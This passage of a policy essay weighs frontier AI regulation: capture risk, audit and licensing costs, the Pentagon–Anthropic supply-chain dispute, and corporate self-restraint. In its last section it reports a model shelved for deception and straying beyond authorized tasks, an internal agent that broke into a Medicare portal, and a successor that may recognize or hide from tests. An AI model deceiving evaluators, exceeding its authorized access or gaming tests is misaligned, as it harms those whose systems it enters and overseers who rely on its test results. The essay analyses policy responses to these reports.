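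People who move between the regulator and the companies present a similar problem. A former frontier engineer may know which logs to ask for and which excuses to doubt, but may also own shares or hope to return. No frontier AI regulator has existed long enough to have a record of such moves. METR's work with Anthropic is limited evidence that evaluators can stay critical while working closely with a company. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models, but no payment, and still published unfavorable findings. But METR isn't an IVO selling a service, so its conduct is weak evidence of how firms would behave if they needed the developer's business next year.

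Large companies can also benefit from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to comply with. King points out that the July bill reduces this risk by exempting companies without frontier models and requiring its most demanding assessments only from the largest developers.

If the annual audit of a large frontier developer cost $2 million, it would take about 12 percent of the revenue of a company just above that tier's limits, which earns about $17 million a year. But that company also spends at least $333 million a year on AI, and the audit would add at most 0.6 percent to that. The cost of training a frontier model keeps out far more competitors than the audit would.

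A licence that delays a release is a heavier burden. Northlight, the smaller fictional developer, spends about $50 million a month on AI and sells only one model. If a licence for its next model took six months, Northlight would spend $300 million while waiting. A larger rival could pay for the same wait from sales of its other products. This difference gives incumbents a reason to support licensing, and it is a good reason to give the regulator a firm deadline.

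However, exemptions for small companies can be too broad. King would apply the IVO requirement to any company that meets either the revenue test or the spending test, so that it covers laboratories with heavy spending and few sales. The California report takes a similar view, and AVERI agrees.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

People who fear political misuse can point to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The two signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose.

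On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a "significant supply chain risk". The order to remove Claude followed three days later. The restrictions covered the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, but did not affect ordinary customers.

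The department relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August, a federal judge in Northern California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security.

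On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation 2–1 (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems presented a risk covered by a 2018 procurement law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and said it was considering further review.

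Both sides can find support in the rulings. Critics of the government can point to the five days between Anthropic's refusal and Hegseth's determination, and to a judge's finding of retaliation. CCIA, a technology trade group, called the appeals decision "troubling" for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The government's defenders can reply that a military has good reason to avoid a supplier that might object to how it fights, and that an appeals court accepted this.

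I think the dispute strengthens the case for safeguards more than the case against a regulator. The Pentagon acted under existing procurement laws, and the June export order also rested on existing law. Without an AI regulator, officials would still have those powers, with their looser limits. But an emergency order could do much more damage than the Pentagon did, because it could take a model away from every customer.

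Some of the proposed safeguards would have done little in this case. The July bill bars other federal officials from restricting a model over imminent catastrophic risk, but the Pentagon cited the security of its supply chain, so the bar would not have applied. Court review helped Anthropic, but slowly. The California ruling came nearly six months after Hegseth's determination, and the appeals ruling nearly seven. Judges can grant temporary relief sooner, but a 45-day order could easily expire before a full decision. A guaranteed hearing within days, like the one in the withdrawn California initiative, would protect a company better.

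The appeals ruling also suggests that judges may accept an official's view of a security risk even after a political quarrel. An emergency would be harder to invent if an IVO or another expert body outside the Secretary's control had to confirm the technical danger. In a fast-moving crisis, the Secretary could act first and seek confirmation within a few days. Congress could also forbid the Secretary to count a company's contract terms, political opinions or lawsuits as evidence of danger. An official could still hide the real reason for acting, but if emails later revealed it, a judge would have a clear rule to apply.

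An official could also misuse the power by ignoring a danger at a favoured company. No company would sue over that, and the public might never learn of it. To make such favouritism harder, the law could require the Secretary to answer every IVO referral in writing and send the answer to Congress, where members of the other party could question it.

### Whether companies can restrain themselves

Someone worried about both capture and political misuse might prefer to leave these decisions to the companies. The best evidence for this view is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend.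 The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

No frontier AI statute required OpenAI to do this. The company had the test results, understood them and gave up a product launch without a hearing or a lawsuit. A regulator would have struggled to act as quickly and might never have seen the results.

But OpenAI wrote the standard and decided whether the model had met it, so another company could have released a model with the same results. Shelving a release also doesn't stop internal use, and the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal one. In November, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which passed the company's review but showed more signs of recognizing tests. Outsiders have little way of knowing whether OpenAI had solved the earlier problem or the newer model was better at hiding it.

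A company also has less financial reason to be careful than the public would want. Suppose Northlight's next model has a 2 percent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, as in the earlier examples, and a six-month delay would remove 80 percent of that risk. The delay would then be worth $1.6 billion to society.

Northlight's investors value the company at $12 billion, and they can't lose more than that. For them, the delay is worth at most:

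0.02 × 0.8 × $12 billion = $192 million

If the delay costs $300 million, society gains from it but the investors lose. Managers who care about more than money might wait anyway, and OpenAI's decision suggests some do. Waiting becomes harder when a rival is about to release a similar model and take the company's customers.

ARI and its allies object in their letter that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Anthropic's leaders seem to agree that restraint needs some legal backing. According to White's letter, Amodei called in September for companies to "pace the frontier" and has since proposed legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company that slows down alone can fall behind its competitors, but a legal limit would slow them too.

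Voluntary arrangements have still produced much of what outsiders know about frontier models. METR gained access to four companies without a court order, and some of its findings were unwelcome to them. But those companies can withdraw access after a bad report, and a laboratory with something to hide can refuse it from the start.
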